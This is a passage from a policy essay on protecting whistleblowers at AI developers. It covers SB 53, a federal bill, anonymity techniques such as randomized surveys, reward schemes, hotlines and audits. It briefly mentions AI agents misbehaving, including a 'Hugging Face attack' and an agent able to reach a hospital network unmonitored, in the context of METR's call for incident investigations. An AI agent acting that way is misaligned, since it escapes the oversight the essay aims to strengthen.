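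The bill's wording covers the dangerous plan fairly well. The company might argue that it cannot have failed to respond to a danger before the agent starts running, but an engineer whose managers had dismissed her warning could reply that they had already failed to respond. The bill offers weaker protection for the other two reports. SB 53 is a state law, so lying to a California office or breaking a framework does not in itself violate federal law. The engineer would have to show that the skipped test also left a serious danger unaddressed, or rely on state law.

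Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

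Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but want Congress to broaden it using tools from other federal whistleblower laws. Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers, so one would expect him to want more, but the bill could indeed be stronger. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits companies from even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who wants to contact the agency. Under the federal bill, a contract cannot waive an employee's rights, but the bill does not expressly prohibit a company from asking her to sign one that claims to. An engineer who signed such a contract without having read the bill might believe she had given up those rights.

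### The case against broader protection

"Danger" is much vaguer than "violation". When 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing AI development, they presumably thought that some of the industry's work was dangerous. If any such remark gave an employee legal protection, the company would risk a lawsuit whenever it dismissed one of the signers for poor work.

The word "specific" weakens this objection. Federal courts that apply the same standard to government employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A statement that advanced AI could end in disaster would probably not meet that standard, but a warning that a particular agent can reach a hospital's network while nobody reads its logs would have a better chance. Some cases would still be hard to decide, and a company might keep a weak employee longer than it otherwise would to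 avoid such a case.

A broader law would also bring in more unfounded reports. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to employers, notes that the SEC's whistleblower office highlighted frivolous award claims in its latest annual report. The SEC's experience applies only partly here, because the federal AI bill offers no awards, but an employee could still file a weak report to make herself harder to fire.

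Trade secrets and security are a more serious problem, because a report to a regulator that describes a model's design would also interest foreign spies. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The federal bill protects disclosures to any of the 535 members of Congress but sets no rules for how their offices store them. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, which would protect companies' secrets and make it more likely that someone acts on a report.

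Existing trade secret law has the same gap as most whistleblower laws. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reported the dangerous plan might therefore have protection against dismissal but still face a lawsuit over the secrets in her report.

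### If Congress overrides state laws

Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still pass AI-related laws of "general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

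If Congress cancelled SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks, section 1102.5 would probably remain in force because it applies to every industry, but it would protect less. An engineer who reported that her employer had not followed its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law. She would keep her protection only if Congress replaced the requirement with a similar federal one, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

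The draft's safety rules are now in a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. That list does not include whistleblower protection, so SB 53's rules on retaliation might remain while many of the duties whose violation employees could report disappeared.

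Trahan has since proposed letting state laws stand where they are more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Federal politicians can also discourage state protections without passing a law. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate in 2026, after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

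### Proving retaliation

The engineer in the earlier example reported a skipped test and lost her job three months later, officially for emailing herself a work file. Under SB 53, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The report does not have to be the main reason, and a manager's message calling her disloyal might be enough evidence. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not", so the company should lose if the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her for the email alone.

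The shift in the burden of proof matters because the company holds the disciplinary records. If it has dismissed everyone else who sent files home, it can show this and will probably win. If it never enforced the rule before, or has deleted the records, the missing evidence now hurts the company more than the engineer. Section 1102.5 uses the same two steps, and the federal bill borrows similar ones from a law that protects aviation workers. The EU Directive favours employees even more. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

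An employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5. Under the federal bill, she would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court only if it had not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill's six-year limit applies to the court case, although Legal 500 describes it as the time whistleblowers have to file a claim. The bill takes its Labor Department procedure from the aviation law, which allows 90 days for the initial complaint. Unless Congress sets a different limit, an engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could lose her claim.

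An employee who won under the federal bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity, which could matter more than the doubling. For example, an engineer whose case lasts three years might have lost $300,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in vesting equity. If equity counts as pay, she would receive $7.8 million before interest. If only salary counts, she would receive $1.8 million before interest and have to argue for the $3 million of equity as a separate loss. A court might also subtract what she earned in another job.

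Many American employers require staff to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case without a jury. Hearings are usually private, so other employees may never learn that a colleague won. SB 53 does not mention arbitration, and a federal appeals court has blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. The federal bill would let whistleblowers go to court even if their contracts required arbitration, which is one of its clearest benefits for staff in California.

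### Why a late remedy may not change the decision

An engineer deciding whether to report has to compare an immediate loss with compensation she might receive years later. Suppose she would lose $3 million of equity, has an even chance of winning it back in three years, and values money 10% less for each year she has to wait. That chance is worth about $1.1 million today. Even if the court doubled the award, the chance would be worth only about $2.3 million, and she would need a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. She would also have to find another job in a small industry while suing one of its main employers.

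Even a fast court would be too slow to help some employees. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job may have to leave the country after 60 days, but the federal bill could make her wait 180 days before filing a lawsuit.

Courts can shorten the wait by acting before they decide the case. Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask a judge for a temporary order, which could put her back in her job if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider how the dismissal might discourage other covered employees from using their rights, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Under the aviation procedure in the federal bill, the Labor Department can also order reinstatement before its final decision.

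A temporary order under SB 53 cannot stop a company from firing someone for unrelated conduct, and the two sides usually disagree about whether the conduct was unrelated. The engineer would also return to the same managers and colleagues, and a judge probably could not order them to stop ignoring her.

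## Anonymity, rewards and other ways to increase reporting

A ban on retaliation leaves much of the risk of reporting in place, because a court can usually offer an engineer only a late and uncertain remedy. A company or government can reduce that risk by making it harder to identify who reported. It can also pay people for taking the risk, or give them better reason to expect that someone will act on their report.

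### When anonymity hides very little

An anonymous report leaves out the engineer's name but not the other clues to her identity. In the example of the skipped test, only four people knew enough to recognise the violation. If the manager considers them equally likely to have complained, there is a 25% chance, as far as he knows, that it was any one of them. He can probably narrow it down further, since one of the four may have argued with him about the test, or the report may quote a message that only two of them received. He can also retaliate without identifying anyone, for instance by taking all four off the next release.

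Anonymity protects a reporter better when more people know the reported fact. If the release tool showed the missing test to all 24 people who knew part of the story, each of them would have about a 4% chance of being the person who made the same report. But a company cannot do this for work it must keep secret from most of its staff, which may include some of its most dangerous work.

Investigators usually need to ask questions, and each answer can give another clue to who made the report. Even with an encrypted inbox like the EU AI Office's, an engineer reporting a violation has to judge which details are safe to give. Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in their 30 cases sought anonymity, but Beri and Baker attribute this largely to having studied famous people.

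Whether a whistleblower's identity stays protected after the report also matters. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) contrast two American programmes in *Motivating Whistleblowers*. The SEC protects a whistleblower's identity during its investigations. The False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government, exposes whistleblowers because they have to file a court case.

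### Making a report less revealing

Even a perfectly anonymous channel can reveal who made a report if the company acts only when it receives one. Suppose a board investigates a team only after a complaint, and the manager knows that only one engineer could have complained. When investigators arrive, he knows that she complained.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a misbehaving manager who can credibly threaten to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if someone above him intervenes. The more closely interventions follow the whistleblower's messages, the more the manager learns about what was reported, and the better he can target his threats. A board that responds too readily to complaints may therefore stop receiving any.

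The board can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating without a complaint. Suppose the manager has promised to ruin the engineer's career if anyone investigates. If the board investigates only after complaints, she is safe as long as she says nothing. If it also investigates 20% of the time when nobody has complained, she faces a 20% risk even if she says nothing, so complaining raises her risk by 80 percentage points instead of 100. If the board also declines to act on 30% of complaints, complaining raises her risk by only 50 points. But the board will then sometimes investigate a well-run team and sometimes ignore a genuine warning.

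A survey can apply the same idea to its answers. Suppose a developer asks 100 employees whether they saw a colleague use a model before its required tests were complete. The computer always records a "yes" as "yes" but switches 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 10 people answer "yes", the computer switches about 18 of the other 90 answers, so about 28 records show "yes". Each of those records has about a 36% chance of being genuine. A manager who saw the file could not tell which employees had really said "yes".

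The company can still recover the true rate, because it knows how often the computer switched an answer:

(0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

### The survey of garment workers

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this method at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two factories and asked whether supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. About half of the workers, chosen at random, answered direct questions. For the rest, the computer switched 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this beforehand.

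The table compares the share of workers who reported each kind of harassment under the two methods. The first column gives the share who said, when asked directly, that they had been harassed and had told the factory through its internal channels.

| | Told the factory | Said so when asked directly | Said so when some answers were switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
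| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The last column already excludes the switched answers. In the paper's main estimates, which compare switching with the plainest form of direct questioning, switching increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. The larger percentages start from very low rates, and each increase was between four and five percentage points. The factory's own channels would have revealed only about a quarter as many threatened workers as the protected survey did.

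The method is complicated, so Boudreau and colleagues checked whether confusion could explain the increase. About 9% of the workers in the switched group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers changed all of those workers' recorded answers to "no", the increases shrank but were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The explanation could also have made workers trust the interviewers more, so the interviewers asked everyone directly about another sensitive topic, whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Both groups answered "yes" about equally often, which suggests that the workers were responding to the specific protection.

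Two simpler changes had less effect, and neither clearly increased reporting. In some interviews, the interviewer chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In others, she left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, as many workplace surveys do to reassure people. Without the team, it was impossible to see where the problems were.

The result gives AI developers more reason to try the method than to expect any particular number. The garment workers reported what supervisors had done to them personally, while an engineer would usually be reporting a broken rule that had not harmed her. Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses risk the same retaliation as victims but may gain less from speaking up. They also assume that nobody reports harassment that did not happen. An engineer who wants the whole company to slow down might exaggerate, and switching answers would not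 reveal that.

### Why the method suits surveys

In an older version of this technique, respondents do the switching themselves. Someone might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or two whatever the truth, and answer honestly otherwise. Frightened people often ignore the die and say "no". Once managers realise this, a "yes" looks genuine again and respondents lose their protection. When a computer does the switching, it records some answers as "yes" even if every employee is too scared to report.

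The employees then have to trust whoever runs the computer. In Bangladesh, an institute at a respected university ran the survey. Staff at an AI developer would understand the mathematics easily, but might reasonably doubt that software controlled by their employer was deleting their original answers. It would be better for an outside body to run the survey.

The survey's estimate is more precise if the computer fixes in advance how many people it will record as "yes" whatever they say. Suppose 400 employees take the survey and 10% of them answer "yes". If the computer gives each employee a separate 20% chance of being picked, the number picked varies by chance, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. If it picks exactly 80 of the 400, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. But fixing the number within each team also makes it easier for a manager who sees the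 records to infer that someone answered "yes". If he knows that the computer picked exactly one person in a team of five, and two records show "yes", at least one must be genuine.

None of this works well for a single detailed allegation. The computer can turn "no" into "yes" because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one. It might be able to write a convincing account of a named manager skipping a test in March, but investigators would soon find that the manager hadn't skipped it, and an innocent person would be under suspicion until they did. A company also couldn't fairly discipline anyone over a record with a 36% chance of being genuine. It could instead use the survey to decide which teams' release records to check, since a mistaken check takes little effort and punishes nobody.

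Another way to protect people who make detailed allegations is escrow, which keeps a complaint sealed until a second person complains about the same manager, so that nobody has to accuse the manager alone. In the garment factories, this would have left most complaints sealed. When a team had at least one worker willing to report a threat, the chance that it had a second such worker was only 17%. For sexual harassment, the chance was 8%. These estimates cover about seven workers per team, so the full teams probably contained more victims.

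Escrow could work better for the skipped test, which four people knew about, but only if it made them much more willing to report. If each has a 5% chance of reporting openly, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. If escrow raised each person's chance to 30%, at least two would complain 35% of the time. If it raised the chance only to 10%, at least two would complain 5% of the time, and the company would hear about the violation less often than with open reporting.

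### What a reward would have to be worth

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to successful enforcement with sanctions over $1 million. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Two of them shared about $98 million, so the other 45 averaged about $3.5 million each. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of just over $60 million for 48 people. Awards often come years after a tip, so the annual total is a poor measure of how many people came forward that year.

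Many people who claim whistleblower awards get nothing. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people. It also approved an award for a whistleblower who had helped substantially but received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any.

For a potential whistleblower, the value of an award is the sanction multiplied by her share and by the chance that she receives it. Suppose an engineer expects reporting to cost her $1 million, perhaps because she sees a one in three chance of losing $3 million in equity. She would receive 20% of any sanction and thinks she has a 20% chance of success. The sanction at which she breaks even is

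$1 million / (0.20 × 0.20) = $25 million

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California paid awards on the same terms, the engineer could receive at most $200,000 for a single violation, and her 20% chance of getting it would be worth $40,000, or 4% of her expected loss. She would break even only if the state proved 25 violations and obtained the maximum penalty for each. A single maximum penalty would also just miss the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million.

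The size of the fine matters far more here than the engineer's share of it. Raising her share to 30% would increase her expected reward from $40,000 to $60,000. The EU's maximum fine for misleading the Commission is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. A 20% share of that fine, with a 20% chance of success, would be worth $12 million. In the United States, an engineer whose company had misled investors about its safety tests might be able to use the SEC programme, where fines can be large, but she would earn nothing for reporting a broken safety promise that misled no investor.

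A government could instead pay a fixed sum for information that it verifies, whether or not it collects a fine. With a 20% chance of success, the engineer would need a $5 million payment. The SEC funds its awards from sanctions, and its award fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. California could not fund $5 million payments this way, because each would use up five maximum penalties. It would need another source, such as an annual fee on developers.

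Better anonymity would reduce the reward needed. If it cut the engineer's chance of losing the $3 million from one in three to one in ten, her expected loss would fall to $300,000 and the break-even sanction to $7.5 million. She may also accept less than full compensation because she thinks reporting is right. If doing the right thing is worth $600,000 to her, the reward from a $10 million sanction would cover the remaining $400,000 of her original $1 million expected loss.

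### Whether money helps or crowds out conscience

Butler and colleagues cite a study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Employees exposed 41% of cases in industries where they could receive a reward under the False Claims Act, and 14% elsewhere. The gap suggests that rewards increase reporting, but the industries differ in other ways. For example, staff may recognise fraud against a government health programme more easily than misleading accounts. The comparison also leaves out frauds that nobody uncovered.

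Experiments avoid those problems by controlling who can earn a reward. In Butler and colleagues' laboratory game, participants joined small firms in which a manager could break the law to benefit everyone in the firm at the expense of the public. If an employee reported the manager, he was always fined. Reporting cost the employee money in some versions and earned her a profit in others. Some participants playing the public could also send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

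The 2017 version of *Motivating Whistleblowers* found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from caring about public opinion. The prospect of being judged increased reporting in some conditions and reduced it in others. The stakes were small amounts of money and a drawing of a face, so the experiment is better evidence that rewards and social motives can coexist than of how an engineer would weigh the risk to her career.

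A field experiment in Afghanistan gave a less encouraging result. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, education ministry employees could confidentially report colleagues who failed to turn up for work. Randomly selected employees could earn money for reporting. Some saw examples of the penalties their colleagues might face, while others were guaranteed that the government would never see their reports.

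| | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might face penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Government would not see the reports | 6% | 12% |

Rewards doubled reporting when reports could not hurt anyone, but reduced it by a third when they could. The paper's explanation for the drop is that people dislike being paid to harm others. An engineer might feel the same about a reward for getting a teammate dismissed. She might mind less if the money came from a fine on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is closer to how the SEC's programme works. The Afghan employees also did not have to risk a fortune to report, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a reward mainly compensates them for what they expect to lose.

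Rewards could also discourage reports that don't qualify for them. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports an experiment in which incentive programmes sometimes reduced reporting below the level with no incentive. ASIS International (2018) explains that a large reward can shift someone's motive from doing the right thing to earning money, so she may stay silent when a report would earn nothing. This is a danger for AI because most broken promises would probably lead to small fines or none. A programme that advertised multimillion-dollar awards might lead an engineer to think that a skipped test was too minor to report.

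Whistleblowers can act out of conscience even when they stand to receive a reward. Beri and Baker cite research on people who sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act and could receive 15–25% of the money recovered. The three motives these whistleblowers reported most often were integrity, justice and altruism, though their accounts probably flatter them somewhat. Many could have been motivated by both conscience and money, and money may have mattered most to those who could not otherwise have afforded to follow their conscience.

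Given this evidence, rewards seem most useful for serious violations by the company as a whole, where both the personal risk of reporting and the fine would be large. They seem least useful for a small breach by a colleague, where the engineer mainly needs an easy way to tell someone.

### False, late and external reports

The British financial regulators opposed paying whistleblowers in 2014, and Butler and colleagues say the regulators were wrong to claim that there was no evidence of any benefit. The usual worry is that rewards attract false reports. A few people can also flood a system with tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent over 14,000 of them, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). The same pair had sent nearly 7,000 the year before. Carlton Fields calculates that the SEC received about 11,000 tips from everyone else in each year, so the pair account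 for almost all of the apparent growth.

At two hours each, those 14,000 tips would occupy about seven officials for two years, though officials could probably dismiss most of them much faster. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. An AI programme could screen tips more easily in one respect, because only a few thousand people work at each frontier developer and a lawyer could confirm that an anonymous tipster was one of them.

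A reward that depends on a successful case pays nothing for most false tips, but some temptation to lie remains. The $5 million that would persuade the engineer with a 20% chance of success would be worth $50,000 to a liar with a 1% chance. If careless officials let the liar's chance rise to 5%, it would be worth $250,000. So the larger the reward, the more accurately officials have to check claims, and the more a government needs a penalty for people who knowingly lie. Economists, including Givati in 2016, have tried to work out the best reward mathematically, but Beri and Baker observe that such models explain little about what motivates whistleblowers. That matters because a model in which everyone prefers more money would have predicted the opposite of what happened in one of the two Afghan groups.

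Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) examined whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement, which could mean that many of the claims were meritless. The other 70% were not necessarily lies, because an honest employee can be mistaken, or right but unable to prove it. The study also found that the whistleblowers who sued seemed adequately compensated for their losses.

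Companies also complain that rewards lead staff to bypass internal channels. In the same lawsuits, only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the authorities. But they were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance, and those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of the whistleblowers who went straight to the authorities therefore seem to have judged their employers correctly. Requiring everyone to report internally first would do the most harm at companies with the worst internal reporting. The SEC lets whistleblowers choose and may pay more to those who used an internal channel.

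Paying an engineer a share of the fine can also encourage delay, because she could earn more by waiting until one skipped test has become ten. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. An AI programme should probably be stricter, because reporting the theft of a model's weights a year later can't undo it. A payment that didn't depend on the fine and shrank with each month of delay would give her a reason to report the first skipped test.

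### Hotlines that hardly anyone uses

Most of these problems matter less if employees can report a violation inside the company and see it corrected. *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites a 2020 George Washington University study by Stubben and Welch, which covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

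Reporting might explain this, if managers hear about problems early and fix them before anyone sues. Alternatively, well-run companies might both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. Either way, the finding is evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company. If an executive received a bonus for reducing the number of reports, the easiest way to earn it could be to frighten employees out of reporting.

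A low number of reports may mean that staff saw few violations, told their managers informally, or kept quiet. A survey can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees receives six reports in a year about breaches of its safety framework. If a survey with switched answers suggests that 4% of staff, or about 120 people, saw a breach, then very few of them used the hotline. If it suggests 0.3%, or about nine people, six reports would be a good result, although a survey would need very high participation to measure such a low rate.

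Some employees avoid even learning how to report. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. An engineer who has just seen a violation might well skip the course for that reason. A company could prevent this by requiring everybody to take the course, so that managers couldn't infer anything from who attends.

Besides the number and outcome of reports, AIWI wants companies to publish how satisfied the reporters were and what share of them later left the company. The share who left is especially useful because a company cannot easily improve it by rewriting a policy. Suppose 12% of all staff leave in a typical year, but six of the 20 people who used the hotline do. The probability of at least six leaving by chance is about 3%. They might have resigned in frustration rather than been pushed out, but the board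 would have good reason to ask why they left. A small developer might have to combine several years of data to avoid revealing who had reported.

Publishing figures on reports is not unusual in other industries. AIWI cites research that found 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### Who receives the report, and what happens next

An independent recipient is someone the accused manager cannot control, such as a board committee, an outside ombudsman or a government office. Reporting to one makes the manager less likely to learn of the report or stop the investigation. Butler and colleagues warn that senior managers who are behind the wrongdoing can use an internal channel to help cover it up. For example, if an engineer's report goes to the executive who ordered her team to skip a test, it only alerts him to the complaint.

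Formal independence may not be enough. A law firm that the company hires to receive reports, and can replace next year, has the same reason to please the company as an auditor the company pays. An outsider may also fail to understand the report. A lawyer would recognise a bribe, but perhaps not that a team had tested the wrong version of a model. Ideally the recipient would have a technical adviser, a fixed term, and the right to go directly to the board or a regulator. No experiment seems to isolate the effect of any of these features.

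Feedback is aimed at witnesses who think that nobody will act, and there is indirect evidence that it would help. In the Afghan experiment, when no reward was offered, employees who expected consequences were more than twice as likely to report as those who expected none. A reply such as "we are looking into it" does little to create that expectation. Telling the engineer that the company had found two untested models and withdrawn both would be more convincing. The company could also publish short accounts of resolved cases, without names, so that staff who have never reported learn that reporting works.

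However, visible action can expose the reporter. If the company withdraws an untested model two days after a complaint, the manager will wonder which of the four witnesses complained. Based on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument, the company could reduce this risk by checking several teams' models at once, or by running such checks regularly, so that a check on the manager's team does not imply a complaint. This takes longer than checking only the model in question, and in an emergency the company may have to act at once and accept the risk of exposing the reporter.

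Legal advice helps an engineer before she has told anyone. She may not know whether a skipped test breaks the law, which officials she can safely tell, or whether she may copy the evidence. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds, and support those in psychological distress. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers. Such a visa would help an engineer who has 60 days to find another sponsor more than a lawsuit would.

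Good legal advice is expensive, and rewards affect who can get it. A lawyer may work for a share of a future award, but not if there will be no award. If he takes a third, the sanction at which the engineer breaks even rises from $25 million to $37.5 million. For violations with small fines, somebody else, such as a charity or a public fund, would have to pay him. The lawyer would also need enough technical help to understand the problem, and a secure way to receive documents that the company regards as trade secrets.

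People also have to know that help exists. Beri and Baker note that earlier whistleblower programmes sometimes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them. The US Justice Department's newer reward scheme, begun in August 2024, received over 250 tips in its first few months, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. An office for AI whistleblowers would need to reach far fewer people, and could ask developers to give its contact details to every new employee.

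## Using audits and staff reports together

An engineer who reports a violation can rarely prove it, but can point an auditor to evidence she might otherwise miss. In the example of the skipped test, an auditor who drew eight of the year's forty internal deployments had a one in five chance of examining the one from March. If the engineer tells her which deployment to check, she can go straight to it. She can then use the system logs to establish when staff began using the model, and base her finding on those logs without mentioning the engineer.

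### Confirming a report without exposing its source

An auditor can reveal a source by what she asks for. If an engineer reports a violation in a March deployment and the auditor requests only the March logs, the manager will guess that someone complained, and only four people could have. She protects the engineer better by including the March deployment in her usual sample of eight, where it would have appeared 20% of the time anyway. If the manager already saw a 10% chance of a complaint, finding March on the list should raise his estimate only to about 36%. With a sample of 20 deployments, it would rise to 18%, but the auditor would have more than twice as much to examine. She also has to treat every deployment in the sample alike, because asking for extra documents about one of them would undo the protection.

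A staff report can also trigger an unplanned audit. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The same approach could work for staff reports. Fully auditing every report would be wasteful, since forty reports a year at $300,000 each would cost $12 million. An auditor with standing access to the logs could check many of them far more cheaply and save the full audit for those that hold up. She would need to receive the reports directly, or at least see a complete numbered list, because a company that decides which reports are serious could dismiss them all.

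### The chance that at least one check works

Two checks catch more than one even if they never cooperate. Four secret audits a year have a one in three chance of catching a violation that lasts a month. Five witnesses who each have a 5% chance of reporting it have a 23% chance of producing at least one report. If the two checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.23) = 0.48

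This counts every report as a success, including any that a manager suppresses. If managers suppress half of the reports, the combined chance drops to 41%. If the reports go to the auditor instead and she confirms nine in ten, the chance is 47%.

The assumption that the two checks are independent is a harder problem. A management that deceives auditors has to stop people who know the truth from contradicting the records. It can use the same tools, such as a short list of approved interviewees or a broad confidentiality agreement, against both checks. The table shows an invented industry in which half the companies are open and half are deceptive, with averages that match the figures above.

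| | Audit detects the violation | Someone reports it | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open company | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| Deceptive company | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 33% | 23% | 44% |

The average share of violations caught falls only from 48% to 44%, but the two checks together catch just 12% of violations at deceptive companies, where outsiders need them most. Of the companies that broke a rule but had no audit finding and no staff report, 79% would be deceptive. Outsiders should therefore not treat a clean audit and a lack of staff reports at the same company as independent evidence of compliance.

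Deception increases the company's risk of being reported because it creates more witnesses. Suppose the manager needs six more people to alter records of the skipped test. If each had the same 5% chance of reporting as the four original witnesses, the chance of at least one report would rise from 19% to 40%. But accomplices have more to lose by reporting. If each had only a 1% chance of doing so, the total would rise to only 23%.

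Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar view of deception by states. Their working paper describes six largely independent ways to check whether a country is following agreed rules on large-scale AI. Three use technical monitoring of AI chips, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, while much of the chip technology still has to be built and tested. But they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing and interviews would be, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

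Companies have less power over their staff than states do, but the same reasoning supports using checks that management cannot all control by the same means. Former employees can report violations without fear of dismissal, although some could still lose equity. A company administrator cannot edit logs held outside the company.

### Interviews that give everyone a reason to meet the auditor

When auditors pick interviewees from a list, employees can talk to them without drawing attention by asking for a meeting. Confidential interviews can therefore bring in information from people who would never use a hotline. Homewood and colleagues recommend staff interviews for all but the most minimal compliance reviews, and cite earlier research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

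Interviews can also reveal a violation that no single interviewee recognises. In the skipped-test example, an auditor could ask one employee when his team started using the model and another when the test was finished, then compare the dates. Neither employee would have accused anybody, and they might not realise that their answers mattered.

Whom the auditor interviews makes a large difference. If she draws 30 names at random from a staff of 3,000, she has only a 4% chance of reaching any of the four people who knew the whole story. If she draws 12 at random from the 24 people closest to the deployment, including all four, the chance is 95%.

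Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to such reviews. Staff may hold back for the same reasons they avoid reporting. Homewood and colleagues also suggest appointing an internal liaison to streamline communication, and note that legal teams might need to monitor what reviewers see. Both measures are sensible for controlling costs and protecting secrets, but they can make self-censorship worse. A liaison who arranges the interviews knows who attended, and few engineers would criticise their manager in front of a company lawyer. The liaison could book the room and leave the auditor to choose and contact the interviewees.

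The most thorough version has every employee visit the auditor on a regular schedule, so that a visit doesn't reveal who has reported something. It would suit the case Baker and colleagues consider, in which a state wants to suppress whistleblowers, but a company could use it too. All visits would have to last equally long, because colleagues would notice if most people left after half an hour and one engineer stayed for two hours. Anyone with more to say would need a private way to continue the conversation later.

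Such visits take a lot of time. Six interviewers who each saw ten people a day would need 50 working days to see a staff of 3,000, though they could see the 300 people who work most closely with the most capable models in a week. No AI developer appears to have tried this. Routine visits might also become a formality in which everyone says that things are fine. Specific questions, such as whether anyone on the team used a model before its tests were finished, would be harder to evade, since a false answer would be a deliberate lie.

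### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Outside auditors visit only periodically, and companies are reluctant to tell them everything. An internal audit team is present between those visits, when someone might skip a required test, and already works under the company's security rules. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a team that would continually assess how a developer manages risk, remain independent of senior management, and report directly to the board. He suggests that the team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

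An internal audit team could examine reports that involve the most sensitive secrets. An engineer worried about a model's architecture might not be allowed to describe it to an outsider, but she could show the design to an internal auditor, who could then tell the board whether the concern was sound.

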